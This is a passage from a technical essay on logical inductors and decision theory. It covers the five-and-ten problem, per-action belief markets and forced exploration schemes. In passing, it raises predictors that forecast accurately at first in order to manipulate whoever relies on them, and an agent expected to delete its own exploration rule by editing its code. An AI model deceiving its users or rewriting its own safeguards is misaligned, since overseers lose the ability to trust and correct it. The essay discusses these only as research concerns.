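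Another of their theorems, called non-dogmatism, keeps the probability of a sentence from converging to 0 unless the theory refutes the sentence. For example, a trader could start with 1 dollar and buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most half of its remaining money each time. If the price went to 0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares with its dollar, and its gains would have no limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. But the deductive process can run the agent's program and prove that it doesn't output 10. After that, shares in "Aₙ = 10" are worthless in every remaining world, so this trader can't keep their price up.

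### Payoffs that are already proven

Slepnev objected in the comments that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs. He suggested that Garrabrant's problem might therefore lie in the approximation rather than in what the inductor approximates.

Eisenstat agreed that ideas from the proof-based work solve this example. He proposed making the inductor propositionally consistent, so that its prices always treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly, and having it assign probability 1 to everything already proven. An ordinary inductor only approaches these conditions over time.

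This works because the formula Uₙ = Aₙ/10 gives a short proof of "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1". Suppose the deductive process has found this proof and its simple consequences by day n. Then for any x below 1, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ > x" must have the same price as "Aₙ = 10". By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of "Uₙ > x" given "Aₙ = 10" is 1, even if "Aₙ = 10" has price 0, because of the convention for that case. The conditional expectation for the 10 is therefore 1, the maximum. The 5 can at best tie, and ties go to the 10. The wealthy trader can't change this, because the price of "takes the 10 and gets 0" is now exactly 0 however many shares the trader orders.

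However, Eisenstat regarded the five-and-ten problem as an illustration of harder decisions, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalize from experience. Suppose the payoff for taking the 10 depends on a calculation that takes much longer than n days. On day n the inductor has no proof of the payoff, so Eisenstat's two conditions don't determine the payoff's price.

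Earlier days don't settle the matter either if the agent took the 5 on all of them. For each of those days, the deductive process eventually proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10". It also proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", because the agent took the 5 and a false premise implies anything. An inductor that extrapolates from these theorems has equally strong support for both patterns. Eisenstat would have liked to carry over more from the proof-based work but thought this was a different kind of problem that would need new ideas.

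### Is the wealthy trader a fair example?

A commenter, William_S, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is the basic problem or just one way the design can fail. He suggested that, before each decision, the design could add well-funded traders that bet on every possible action. These would keep each action's probability above some minimum, which he hoped would make the troublesome trader lose its wealth.

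Eisenstat replied that a higher probability would not be enough. Suppose the new traders raise the price of "takes the 10" from 0.001 to 0.1 dollars. The wealthy trader can still hold the conditional probability of getting nothing at 0.9 by pushing the price of "takes the 10 and gets 0" to 0.09. Its contracts still cost nothing and pay nothing when the agent takes the 5. The traders that bought "takes the 10" for 10 cents lose their money instead. The wealthy trader loses only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

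Each time the agent took the 10, a trader with 1,000 dollars who backed the false belief with 100 contracts at q = 0.9 would lose 90 dollars, so it could afford only eleven such losses. Garrabrant therefore considers making the agent explore, but he shows that this gives the wrong result when the agent earns more by being predicted to take the 5.

Eisenstat was less certain about whether the example is representative. The dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often assume the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. He expected this partly because of a concern about the universal prior, a prediction method that gives more weight to simpler programs. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict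 accurately for a while in order to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions.

The original algorithm's weights also give the first trader on the list half of the 2 dollars that the pool can lose, and the second trader a quarter. The order of the list is arbitrary, so a trader with a false belief about the 10 could come first. Even a trader that isn't hostile could have such a belief, because it might predict everything that happens very well and have a bad rule for the one case that never happens.

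Still, Garrabrant's argument shows only that failure is possible. If the wealthy trader instead bet that the 10 yields 10 dollars, the agent would take the 10 and the trader's bets would prove correct. Both inductors satisfy the criterion, so the criterion alone doesn't determine which bill the agent will take. Neither Garrabrant nor the commenters estimate how often an inductor would lead the agent to take the 5.

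### Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

The same problem may also occur outside logical induction, in idealized Bayesian agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and plans for the highest reward. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. The variant, joint AIXI, instead predicts its actions and observations together and then conditions on its action, much as Garrabrant's agent does.

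Wyeth and Hutter found a different failure in an environment where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct sequence of rewards falls to 0. This is a mistake about actions the agent does take, so it isn't a spurious counterfactual. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If they rescale its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class they study.

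*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap that Garrabrant found. It starts from results by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about agents that model only their surroundings. Under suitable assumptions, such agents approach a state in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens. But their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be false. An agent may believe that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic, and it never finds out that this is wrong because it never changes its behavior.

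Meulemans and colleagues extend this framework to agents that also predict their own actions. They require such an agent to give every possible history a probability above zero, so that its conditional beliefs are always defined, but this provides no evidence about actions the agent never takes. In their general setting, where agents must learn what rewards they will get, they conclude that the possible equilibria are mathematically the same for both kinds of agent. Agents that predict themselves can therefore have the same uncorrected beliefs as those that don't.

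False beliefs about untaken actions do less harm when agents know their payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know what each outcome is worth to them. They proved that in these games, agents that model only their surroundings behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This fits Eisenstat's observation that proven payoffs solve the simple five-and-ten problem. But Meulemans and colleagues show that the corresponding result fails for agents that predict their own actions, because such agents may treat their own choice as evidence about what the other players will do.

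An agent that has become certain of its action still needs beliefs about the alternatives. Meulemans and colleagues define these as the limit of a series of models that give every action some probability. In the five-and-ten problem, such models could give probability 1 − ε to "takes the 5 and gets 5" and ε to "takes the 10 and gets 0", where ε shrinks towards 0. In each model, taking the 10 is certain to yield nothing. In the limit, the agent is sure that it will take the 5 and get 5 dollars, and it does. If we replace "gets 0" with "gets 10", the models have the same limit, so the agent cannot learn which belief about the 10 is correct from anything it observes while it takes the 5.

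## How can an inductor give a separate belief state for each action?

Garrabrant's agent gets its belief about the 10 from a ratio of two prices, and both prices go to 0 once the agent settles on the 5. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen, 2016) had already proposed a design that doesn't use this ratio. The market runs once for each available action, with that action given to the traders as an input, and each run produces a belief state for that action. The agent calculates each action's expected utility from that action's belief state and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

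Benson-Tilsen published the design on 27 October 2016, the month after "Logical Induction" appeared, and credits the ideas to Scott Garrabrant, himself and possibly others. The design has one agent for each day: A₁, A₂, A₃, … Each agent chooses a single action and observes nothing beforehand. All the agents follow the same procedure, so Aₙ can work out what earlier agents did by repeating their calculations. In *Index of some decision theory posts*, Benson-Tilsen calls these earlier agents "logically previous", meaning that they come earlier in the order of computation. Aₙ learns from the consequences of their actions.

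### Beliefs about strings of bits

The design uses a variant of the logical inductor called a universal inductor, which Garrabrant introduced in *Universal Inductors*. Each day, it assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each bit can stand for a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so a whole string describes one way all the sentences might turn out.

A universal inductor has an empty deductive process, so it never receives any theorems. Instead, whoever uses it conditions on the bits that stand for proven sentences. Suppose the first bit stands for "1+1=2" and the second for "A₁ = 5", and the inductor gives these probabilities to the first two bits:

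| First two bits | Probability |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.4 |

Once arithmetic proves that 1+1=2, only the last two rows matter. The probability that A₁ takes the 5 is then 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.57. The same inductor can be used for arithmetic or for a stronger theory such as set theory, depending on which bits the user conditions on.

This calculation also divides by the probability of a condition, but here the condition is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for a growing list of axioms stay above some positive number if the axioms are consistent and a program can list them. This guarantee doesn't cover the probability of "A₁ = 10" if A₁ takes the 5.

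*What are universal inductors again* explains how to build a universal inductor, which Garrabrant's earlier post didn't. The construction pools the traders as in the original algorithm. On day n, it finds the most distant bit that any trader has bet on or looked up, and sets a probability for every string of bits up to that one. It treats all later bits as fair coin tosses. To find prices that the traders can't beat, it uses a rule that shifts the probabilities in the direction of the traders' orders, then moves to the nearest set of probabilities that add up to 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. At those probabilities, the traders' orders either cancel out or amount to selling strings that already have price 0, so the traders can't make a profit.

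A universal inductor always treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly because every price on a given day comes from one set of probabilities. Conditioning on proven sentences gives them probability 1, as long as they had a positive probability before. Eisenstat proposed these two conditions for the simple five-and-ten problem.

### Traders that receive an action

An ordinary trader takes the day n and returns a trading strategy. In Benson-Tilsen's design, a trader takes the day and a candidate action for Aₙ, and can return a different strategy for each action. For example, a trader might buy shares in "the agent gets 10 dollars" when the action is taking the 10, and sell them when the action is taking the 5.

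The resulting beliefs form a dictionary, a programmer's word for a table that holds one entry for each key. Here the keys are the actions, and each entry is a probability distribution over bitstrings:

```
ordinary trader:        day               →  trading strategy
trader in this design:  day, action       →  trading strategy
the day's beliefs:      day               →  (action → distribution over bitstrings)
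the agent:              day               →  action
```

Each day also has its own utility function, a program that assigns a utility to a bitstring. The agent computes the average utility under each entry of the dictionary and takes the action with the highest average.

A trader's orders must still change continuously with the prices, but they don't have to change gradually from one action to another. MarketMaker searches for prices separately for each action, so the input stays fixed throughout each search.

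### The recursion

The following program computes the dictionary for day n:

```
Beliefs(n):
 1.   history = empty list
 2.   actions = empty list
 3.   for each day i from 1 to n − 1:
 4.       table = Beliefs(i)
 5.       taken = the action with the highest expected utility,
                  each judged by its own entry in table
 6.       add taken to actions
 7.       add table[taken] to history
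 8.   for each candidate action a:
 9.       strategy = TradingFirm(a, actions, history)
10.       result[a] = MarketMaker(strategy, history)
11.   return result
```

Lines 3 and 4 recompute the dictionary for each earlier day. Line 5 then recomputes the agent's choice on that day from the dictionary and that day's utility function, so the algorithm needs no record of it.

Line 7 stores only the belief state for the action the agent took. If A₁ took the 5, the history contains the market's day 1 prediction for the 5, and the program discards the prediction for the 10. At the end of the loop, the history has one belief state per day, like an ordinary inductor's.

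Lines 8 to 10 run today's markets, one for each candidate action. In each market, a modified TradingFirm gives the action to its traders and pools their orders, and MarketMaker sets prices for the pooled orders. All the markets start from the same history.

The program always finishes, because the calculation for day n calls only calculations for earlier days. Day 1 has no earlier days, so the program goes straight to the markets. The agent Aₙ computes the dictionary, compares the entries and acts, without ever having to run itself to find out what it will do.

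Since the markets share a history, a trader has the same past gains and losses in each. A trader that has made money by predicting digits of π can use this money in both the market for the 5 and the market for the 10. A trader that ignores its input places the same orders in both. If all the traders ignored their inputs, every entry in the dictionary would be the same, so the entries differ only because some traders respond to the action.

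Running a separate inductor for each action would lose this shared knowledge. In Benson-Tilsen's design, a trader can still specialise by placing orders only when its input is the 10.

### Two actions over three days

In the five-and-ten problem, let bit n be 1 if agent Aₙ gets 10 dollars and 0 if it gets 5. If p is the probability that bit n is 1, the expected payoff is 5 + 5p dollars. The correct value of p is 0 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10, but the traders don't know this at first. The prices below are invented, and the traders bet according to what they actually expect. To keep the example short, suppose an ordinary deductive process proves each day's payoff before the next day's trading.

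| Day | Market for the 5 | Market for the 10 | Action taken | Belief state kept | Belief state discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0.7, worth $8.50 | p = 0.5, worth $7.50 | 5 | the one for the 5 | the one for the 10 |
| 2 | p = 0.3, worth $6.50 | p = 0.6, worth $8.00 | 10 | the one for the 10 | the one for the 5 |
| 3 | p = 0.2, worth $6.00 | p = 0.8, worth $9.00 | 10 | the one for the 10 | the one for the 5 |

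On day 1, the traders overrate the 5, so the agent takes it and gets 5 dollars. Traders that bought shares in "bit 1 is 1" in the market for the 5 paid 70 cents for each share, and the shares are now worthless. Traders that sold them made 70 cents on each. The program discards that day's market for the 10, so trades in it don't change anyone's wealth.

On day 2, the traders that overrated the 5 have less money, so p in the market for the 5 falls to 0.3. In the market for the 10, p rises to 0.6, although the agent hasn't taken the 10 yet. It rises because the traders that were right about the 5 also bet that the 10 will pay 10 dollars, and they can now place larger orders in both markets. The agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars, so these traders make another profit and the prices improve again on day 3.

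When the program computes the dictionary for day 4, its history contains the belief state for the 5 from day 1 and the belief states for the 10 from days 2 and 3. A trader can look up the price of "bit 1 is 1" on day 1 and find 0.7. The 0.5 from the market for the 10 isn't in the history, so the trader can't look it up.

The agent finds the right action here because its first mistake was overrating the 5. If it had underrated the 10 instead, it might have taken the 5 every day and kept only belief states about the 5.

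### Why Budgeter needs the past actions

To limit a trader's losses on day n, Budgeter needs the trader's total gains or losses so far. In "Logical Induction", it recalculates the past trades from its inputs each time instead of keeping a running total. Those inputs are the budget, the trader's strategies for every day up to n, and the belief states for the days before n.

In the new design, a trader has several possible strategies for each past day, one per action. Only the strategy for the action the agent took should count. Budgeter can't identify that strategy from the belief states alone, so TradingFirm also needs the list of past actions.

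Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar sells one share in "bit n is 1" when its input is the 5, and buys one when its input is the 10. In the example above, it sold a share for 70 cents on day 1 and bought one for 60 cents on day 2. The first share turned out worthless and the second is worth 1 dollar, so by day 3 the trader has gained 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 dollars and can risk up to 2.10 dollars that day.

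Suppose Budgeter received the wrong action for day 1, the 10 instead of the 5. It would calculate that the trader bought a share for 70 cents and lost all of it. On day 2, before that day's payoff was known, the trader could also lose the 60 cents it paid for its second share. The total possible loss of 1.30 dollars would exceed the budget, so Budgeter would cancel the trader's order for day 3. The trader would drop out of the market even though it was accurate and had never made the 70-cent trade.

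The past actions are the same for every candidate action today, so Budgeter can calculate a trader's past gains once and use them in all of the day's markets.

### The cost

The program above repeats a lot of work. To compute the dictionary for day 3, it computes those for days 1 and 2, and the calculation for day 2 computes the one for day 1 again. This makes four calls to the program, counting the first. In general, the number of calls for day n is

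1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²) = 2ⁿ⁻¹.

By day 30 this is about 537 million calls, each of which runs one market per action.

Storing the results removes this repetition. The dictionary for day i depends only on days up to i, so it never changes once the program has computed it. With two actions, the program then runs two new markets a day, or 60 by day 30, compared with 30 for an ordinary inductor.

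MarketMaker's blind search makes even a single market impractical. For a universal inductor, the search must cover a probability for every string up to the most distant bit in use. If that is the 30th bit, there are more than a billion strings.

The number of markets grows much faster if the agent observes something before it acts. In his index, Benson-Tilsen describes the proposal as covering policies, which specify an action for every possible observation, but the version in his post covers only single actions without observations. An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, so giving each policy its own market would take 1,024 markets a day.

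An inductor can still have beliefs about slow agents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to expect programs to finish if they all finish and an efficient procedure can write out their source code. The probability it assigns on day n to the nth program finishing approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs take to run. An efficient procedure can write out the source code of Aₙ, since it is the same short program each day with a different number in it.

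### How this differs from conditioning

When an agent conditions a single inductor on "Aₙ = 10", a tiny change in price can reverse its choice. If "Aₙ = 10" costs 0.001 dollars and the price of "Aₙ = 10 and the agent gets nothing" falls from 0.0009 to 0.0001 dollars, the conditional probability of getting nothing falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

In Benson-Tilsen's design, the agent looks up the price of "the agent gets nothing" in the market for the 10. If this price is 0.9 dollars, the probability is 0.9, and the price would have to fall by 80 cents for the probability to be 0.1. The agent doesn't use the price of "Aₙ = 10", so it doesn't matter if that price is 0. Traders also don't need conditional contracts, because they can bet on what the 10 would yield by buying ordinary shares when their input is the 10.

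"Aₙ = 10" can still have a price in each market, and this price can be quite different from the one in a single inductor. Suppose a trader buys shares in "Aₙ = a" whenever its input is a. The history contains only markets for actions that the agent took, and the sentence was true in those markets, so the trader has never lost money. When it buys shares in "Aₙ = 10" in today's market for the 10, it pushes their price towards 1, even if the agent then takes the 5.

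A single inductor that has learned that the agent always takes the 5 gives "Aₙ = 10" a probability near 0. In the market for the 10, the same sentence can have a probability near 1, so the belief state for the 10 can describe a world in which the agent takes the 10, as a counterfactual belief should. No trader has to believe that the agent really will take it.

In ordinary probability theory, the probability of an outcome is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each action. If an agent takes the 5 with probability 0.8 and the 10 with probability 0.2, its overall expected payoff must equal 0.8 times its expected payoff given the 5 plus 0.2 times its expected payoff given the 10. A drawback of Benson-Tilsen's design is that nothing connects the entries of the dictionary in this way, so the beliefs for the 10 could differ from what any single inductor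 would believe conditional on the 10. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later post, argues that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the agent.

### What the post claims

Benson-Tilsen claims that the sequence of belief states for the actions actually taken is a universal inductor. In the example above, this sequence starts with the belief state for the 5 on day 1, then the ones for the 10 on days 2 and 3. If the claim is true, no efficient trader can exploit the sequence, even one that receives the agent's action each day.

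The post gives no proof, but the original proof seems to carry over with little change. MarketMaker limits what the pooled traders can gain in the market for the 5 and in the market for the 10. The agent chooses only after MarketMaker has set prices in both markets, so the limit holds for whichever market the program keeps. The pooled traders therefore can't exploit the sequence of kept belief states.

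The pool contains every efficient trader that takes an action as an input, and Budgeter has the correct past actions. So, as in the original proof, none of these traders can exploit the sequence either.

The agent's choice of action doesn't make this argument circular. The agent's action on day n depends on that day's prices, and the traders' orders depend on the action. But MarketMaker has already found suitable prices for every action the agent could take, so it doesn't need to predict which action the agent will choose.

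The claim is somewhat stronger than the ordinary logical induction criterion. A trader that ignores its input is an ordinary trader, so the kept belief states form an inductor in the ordinary sense. They must also resist exploitation by traders that receive the agent's action as input, which an ordinary trader may be unable to compute in time.

For example, suppose the agent takes each bill on half of the days, in an order that no efficient trader can predict. An inductor could price "the agent gets 10 dollars" at 50 cents every day, and ordinary traders could not profit from this. But a trader that knows the action could make 50 cents every day by buying the share when the agent takes the 10 and selling it when the agent takes the 5. To prevent this, the kept prices must approach 1 dollar on the days when the agent takes the 10 and 0 on the days when it takes the 5.

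Benson-Tilsen makes no such claim about the discarded belief states, since trades in those markets never affect a trader's wealth. He presents the design as a natural baseline and warns that it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

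## Does forcing the agent to explore remove spurious beliefs?

An agent that underrates the 10 and always takes the 5 never gets evidence about the 10, whether it conditions one inductor on its action or uses Benson-Tilsen's separate markets. The most direct remedy is to make the agent occasionally take the 10, whatever it expects to get, so that bets about the 10 are settled. Garrabrant reports that this works in the five-and-ten problem, but he also describes a problem in which an exploring agent learns to earn about 11 when it could earn about 104.

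### An agent that surprises its inductor

Garrabrant puts two new lines at the start of the agent program:

```
Aₙ:
    if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, output 5
    if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, output 10
    if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), output 5
    otherwise, output 10
```

In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below ε (epsilon), a small number such as 0.01. With ε at 0.01, if the inductor is more than 99 percent sure that the agent won't take a bill, the agent takes that bill. This is the counterpart of the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it can prove it won't take.

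The program uses no random numbers, but its explorations are still unpredictable. Suppose a wealthy trader keeps the conditional expectation for the 10 near 0, so that the last two lines always choose the 5. The agent then takes the 10 exactly when a share in "Aₙ = 10" costs less than 1 cent. If the price stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take the 10 every day, and a trader could gain more than 99 cents a day by buying the share. If the price stayed above 1 cent, the agent would never take the 10, and a trader could sell the share every day and keep the money.

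The price therefore settles very close to 1 cent, slightly below it on some days and slightly above it on others. No efficient trader can tell these days apart, because one that could would be able to make money from the share. The agent must also take the 10 on about 1 percent of days, because otherwise a trader could profit by always buying the share or always selling it.

Exploration on a fixed timetable would not remove the spurious belief. Suppose the agent took the 10 on every hundredth day. The wealthy trader could bet that taking the 10 yields nothing on the 99 days in between, and bet correctly on the hundredth. It would never lose money, and the agent would keep taking the 5 on those 99 days. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about learning in general. An agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat the day as a different case and ignore what it learned from exploring.

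A trader's orders can depend on the day's prices, so the wealthy trader might back its false belief only when "Aₙ = 10" costs more than 1 cent. But its orders must change continuously with the prices, so it can't switch its bets on and off abruptly at that price.

### What exploration costs the wealthy trader

The wealthy trader from the earlier example can afford to lose 90 dollars on its conditional contracts eleven times. With ε = 0.01, the agent takes the 10 about once every 100 days, so the trader's money lasts about 1,100 days.

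Its opponents' wealth also grows quickly. A trader that takes the other side of one of these contracts risks 10 cents to gain 90. With a budget of 1 dollar it can take ten contracts, and after the first exploration it has 10 dollars. If the price doesn't change, it could have 100 dollars after the second exploration and 1,000 after the third, as much as the wealthy trader had at the start.

Once these traders correct the price, the conditional expectation for taking the 10 rises above 5 dollars and the agent starts to take it. From then on it takes the 5 only when it explores. With ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 dollars a day, which is 5 cents less than if it always took the 10.

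More exactly, Garrabrant states without a proof that the lower density of the days on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level to which the share of days so far on which the agent took the 5 keeps returning as time passes. This share can therefore rise above ε for a while, as long as it keeps coming back down.

Exploration would also help in Benson-Tilsen's design. When the agent explored, the program would keep the belief state for the 10, and traders with false beliefs about the 10 would lose money. But the agent couldn't decide when to explore by checking the price of "Aₙ = 10" in the market for the 10, because that price can be close to 1 dollar even if the agent never takes the 10. It would need a prediction of its action from another source, such as an ordinary inductor.

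### Exploring less and less often

With a fixed ε, the agent keeps making deliberate mistakes at the same rate forever. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits its idea to Garrabrant, examines whether the rate can shrink to 0 without letting the spurious beliefs return. The expected number of explorations must grow without limit, so that a trader that always bets against a good action eventually runs out of money. But the probability of exploring on a given day must approach 0, so that the agent's behavior approaches the best behavior.

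| Probability of exploring on day n | Expected explorations by day 1,000 | By day 1,000,000 | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | no limit |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | no limit |
| 1/n² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 1/2ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only 1/n meets both conditions. With 1/n² or 1/2ⁿ, a trader with enough money can survive every exploration. Meeting both conditions makes learning slow. The trader with 1,000 dollars can afford eleven losses, and at a rate of 1/n the expected number of explorations doesn't reach eleven until about day 33,600.

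The agent explores only when a price falls below a threshold, so a trader might also try to stop it from exploring. Suppose the threshold on day n is 1/n² dollars, and a trader can keep the price of "Aₙ = 10" just above it by buying one share a day. If the agent never takes the 10, the shares become worthless, but the trader loses only about $1.65 in total. With a threshold of 1/n dollars, the trader's losses would grow without limit.

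Even exploring with probability 1/n on day n isn't enough if a trader can choose which days to bet on. Suppose the choices on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on matter most, and the wealthy trader bets against the good action only on those days. The agent explores on them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ..., which add up to only 1. The trader therefore loses only once on average, and it can mislead the agent on those days forever.

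*Density Zero Exploration* repairs this by making the agent explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, which is the sum of the contributions from all the sets that contain that day. Over all the days in X, the set's contributions add up to p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, but the probability of exploring on a given day still approaches 0 over time. Other sets of days don't matter, because an efficient trader can't pick them out either.

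For example, suppose the set of all days has a weight of 1/2 and the powers of 2 have a weight of 1/4. Day 1,024 is the tenth power of 2, so these sets contribute 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/10, or about 2.5 percent, to the probability of exploring. On day 1,023, only the set of all days contributes, adding about 0.05 percent. The agent therefore explores much more often on the days that the trader tried to exploit.

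This guarantee is about the very long run. If we count only the contribution from the set of powers of 2, the expected number of explorations on that set reaches eleven only after more than seven quintillion powers of 2.

Rare exploration also makes the agent's conditional expectations less precise. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points to a theorem about efficient estimators in which estimates get worse as their condition becomes less likely. This again comes from dividing by a small price.

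### Slow feedback

*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the argument that exploration continues forever. The argument relies on traders that sell shares in "the agent explores today". If the agent stopped exploring while these shares still cost about 1/n dollars on day n, such a trader would earn about that much each day, and its total gains would grow without limit. But the argument may fail if the trader has to wait a long time to find out whether the agent explored.

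Suppose the result for day n becomes known on day 2n. On day 1,000, a trader that sells one share every day has received only about 7.50 dollars in total and has 500 unsettled shares, each of which could still cost it a dollar. Its possible losses keep growing, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market even if the agent never explores again. A trader that waits for each result before selling again would sell on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It doesn't exploit the market either, because it can receive at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 dollars.

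A fixed exploration rate ε avoids the problem because each sale earns the trader the same amount however long it waits, whereas a shrinking rate makes later sales worth less.

The post's author later withdrew the objection in an update, calling it not very relevant. It is enough to assume that an efficient program can list an infinite series of days, spaced so that each day's result arrives before the next day in the series. In the example above, the powers of 2 form such a series. The schedule in *Density Zero Exploration* gives every such series its own weight p, so the agent explores on the kth day of the series with probability at least p/k. A trader that sells only on these days always has the result of its previous sale before it sells again, and it would gain without limit if the agent stopped exploring.

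### Disastrous experiments

Taking the 5 by mistake costs 5 dollars, but other mistakes are much worse. Garrabrant's first objection to exploration is that a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions. If an agent explores a fatal option with probability 0.01 at each decision, it has a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. *Musings on Exploration* lists actions that no agent should try, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits.

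Exploring less often delays the disaster but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n from day 2 on, and that each day's exploration is independent of the others. Its chance of never exploring by day N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

By day 1,000 the chance is 0.1 percent, and it keeps falling towards 0. The chance would stay above 0 if the expected number of explorations were limited, but then a wealthy trader could keep betting on a false belief forever. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges this conflict, noting that the agent must never take an action that would destroy everything of value, which rules out unlimited exploration.

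This danger doesn't show up in the five-and-ten problem because each day has its own payoff and nothing carries over to the next. *Musings on Exploration* objects that this setting can't represent an irreversible mistake. It also predicts that an agent able to edit its own code would remove the exploration rule. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent would keep the rule if it could recognize that it needed the rule to reason about alternatives.

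Another commenter defended exploration, arguing that an agent learns mostly from simpler agents like itself. An agent with a huge brain can simulate a slightly smaller one in the same situation and see what happens when it explores, so the larger agent can learn about a choice it faces only once. Any one agent might still make a fatal exploration, but few would. *Musings on Exploration* replied that the simulations speed up learning but don't reduce exploration, since the standard rule still requires infinitely many explorations.

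*Musings on Exploration* favors an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, as AIXI does. But AIXI can also keep a spurious belief, for example if it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular routine leads to hell. The post suggests that the agent could ask a human to choose whenever it suspects it might make an irreversible mistake, and learn from what happens.

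### Taking an action by chance and by choice

Garrabrant considers a different objection more serious. An exploring agent can take an action because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule applies, and these may have different consequences. One difference is how predictable the action is. To show why this matters, he changes the utility function:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1,000

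The agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of up to 100, which depends on the probability the inductor assigns to the agent taking the 5. The amounts below omit the division by 1,000, which only keeps the utility between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the inductor's probability is about 0.99 if the agent usually takes the 5 and about 0.01 if it usually takes the 10.

| The agent's usual choice | Payoff for taking the 5 today | Payoff for taking the 10 today |
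|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| The 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Suppose the agent usually takes the 5 and earns 104. When it explores by taking the 10, it earns 109, because the inductor did not predict this and the agent keeps the bonus. Traders learn that taking the 10 pays 5 more, and the agent switches to the 10. As the agent switches, the inductor gradually lowers its probability for the 5, and the agent's payoff falls to 11. If the agent then explores by taking the 5, it earns only 6, because the inductor still predicts the 10. The agent therefore stays with the 10, although it would earn 104 if it always took the 5 except when exploring.

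The agent's beliefs about any single day are correct, because the inductor has already set its price and taking the 10 does get the agent 5 more. Exploration has removed the spurious beliefs, but it measures only the effect of one unexpected action, not the effect of being an agent that regularly takes that action.

Garrabrant compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller sum on the table. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should leave the smaller sum, because the predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty when the player chooses. In Garrabrant's version, the predictor is the agent's own inductor, so it has no information the agent lacks and can't predict when the agent will explore.

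If a more powerful predictor could foresee every exploration, an agent that explored by taking the 5 would earn 5 + 100 = 105, and one that explored by taking the 10 would earn 10. Exploration would then favor the 5. So an exploring agent may learn opposite lessons about the two bills depending on whether the predictor can foresee its explorations.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Garrabrant's agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate. The agent occasionally explores by defecting, and since the opponent can't predict this, it goes on cooperating and the agent gets 3. These explorations make the opponent's choice look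 independent of the agent's, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even with no risk of getting caught. Stealing as an exploration might turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a single odd event. But if the agent made stealing its normal behavior, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject the agent. An agent that judged stealing only by its explorations would therefore overrate it.

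This leaves Demski and Garrabrant with a dilemma. An agent isn't guaranteed to learn realistic beliefs about the actions it avoids unless it explores, but exploring can lead it to draw wrong conclusions about its actions when something in its environment predicts it or behaves like it.

### Decision markets

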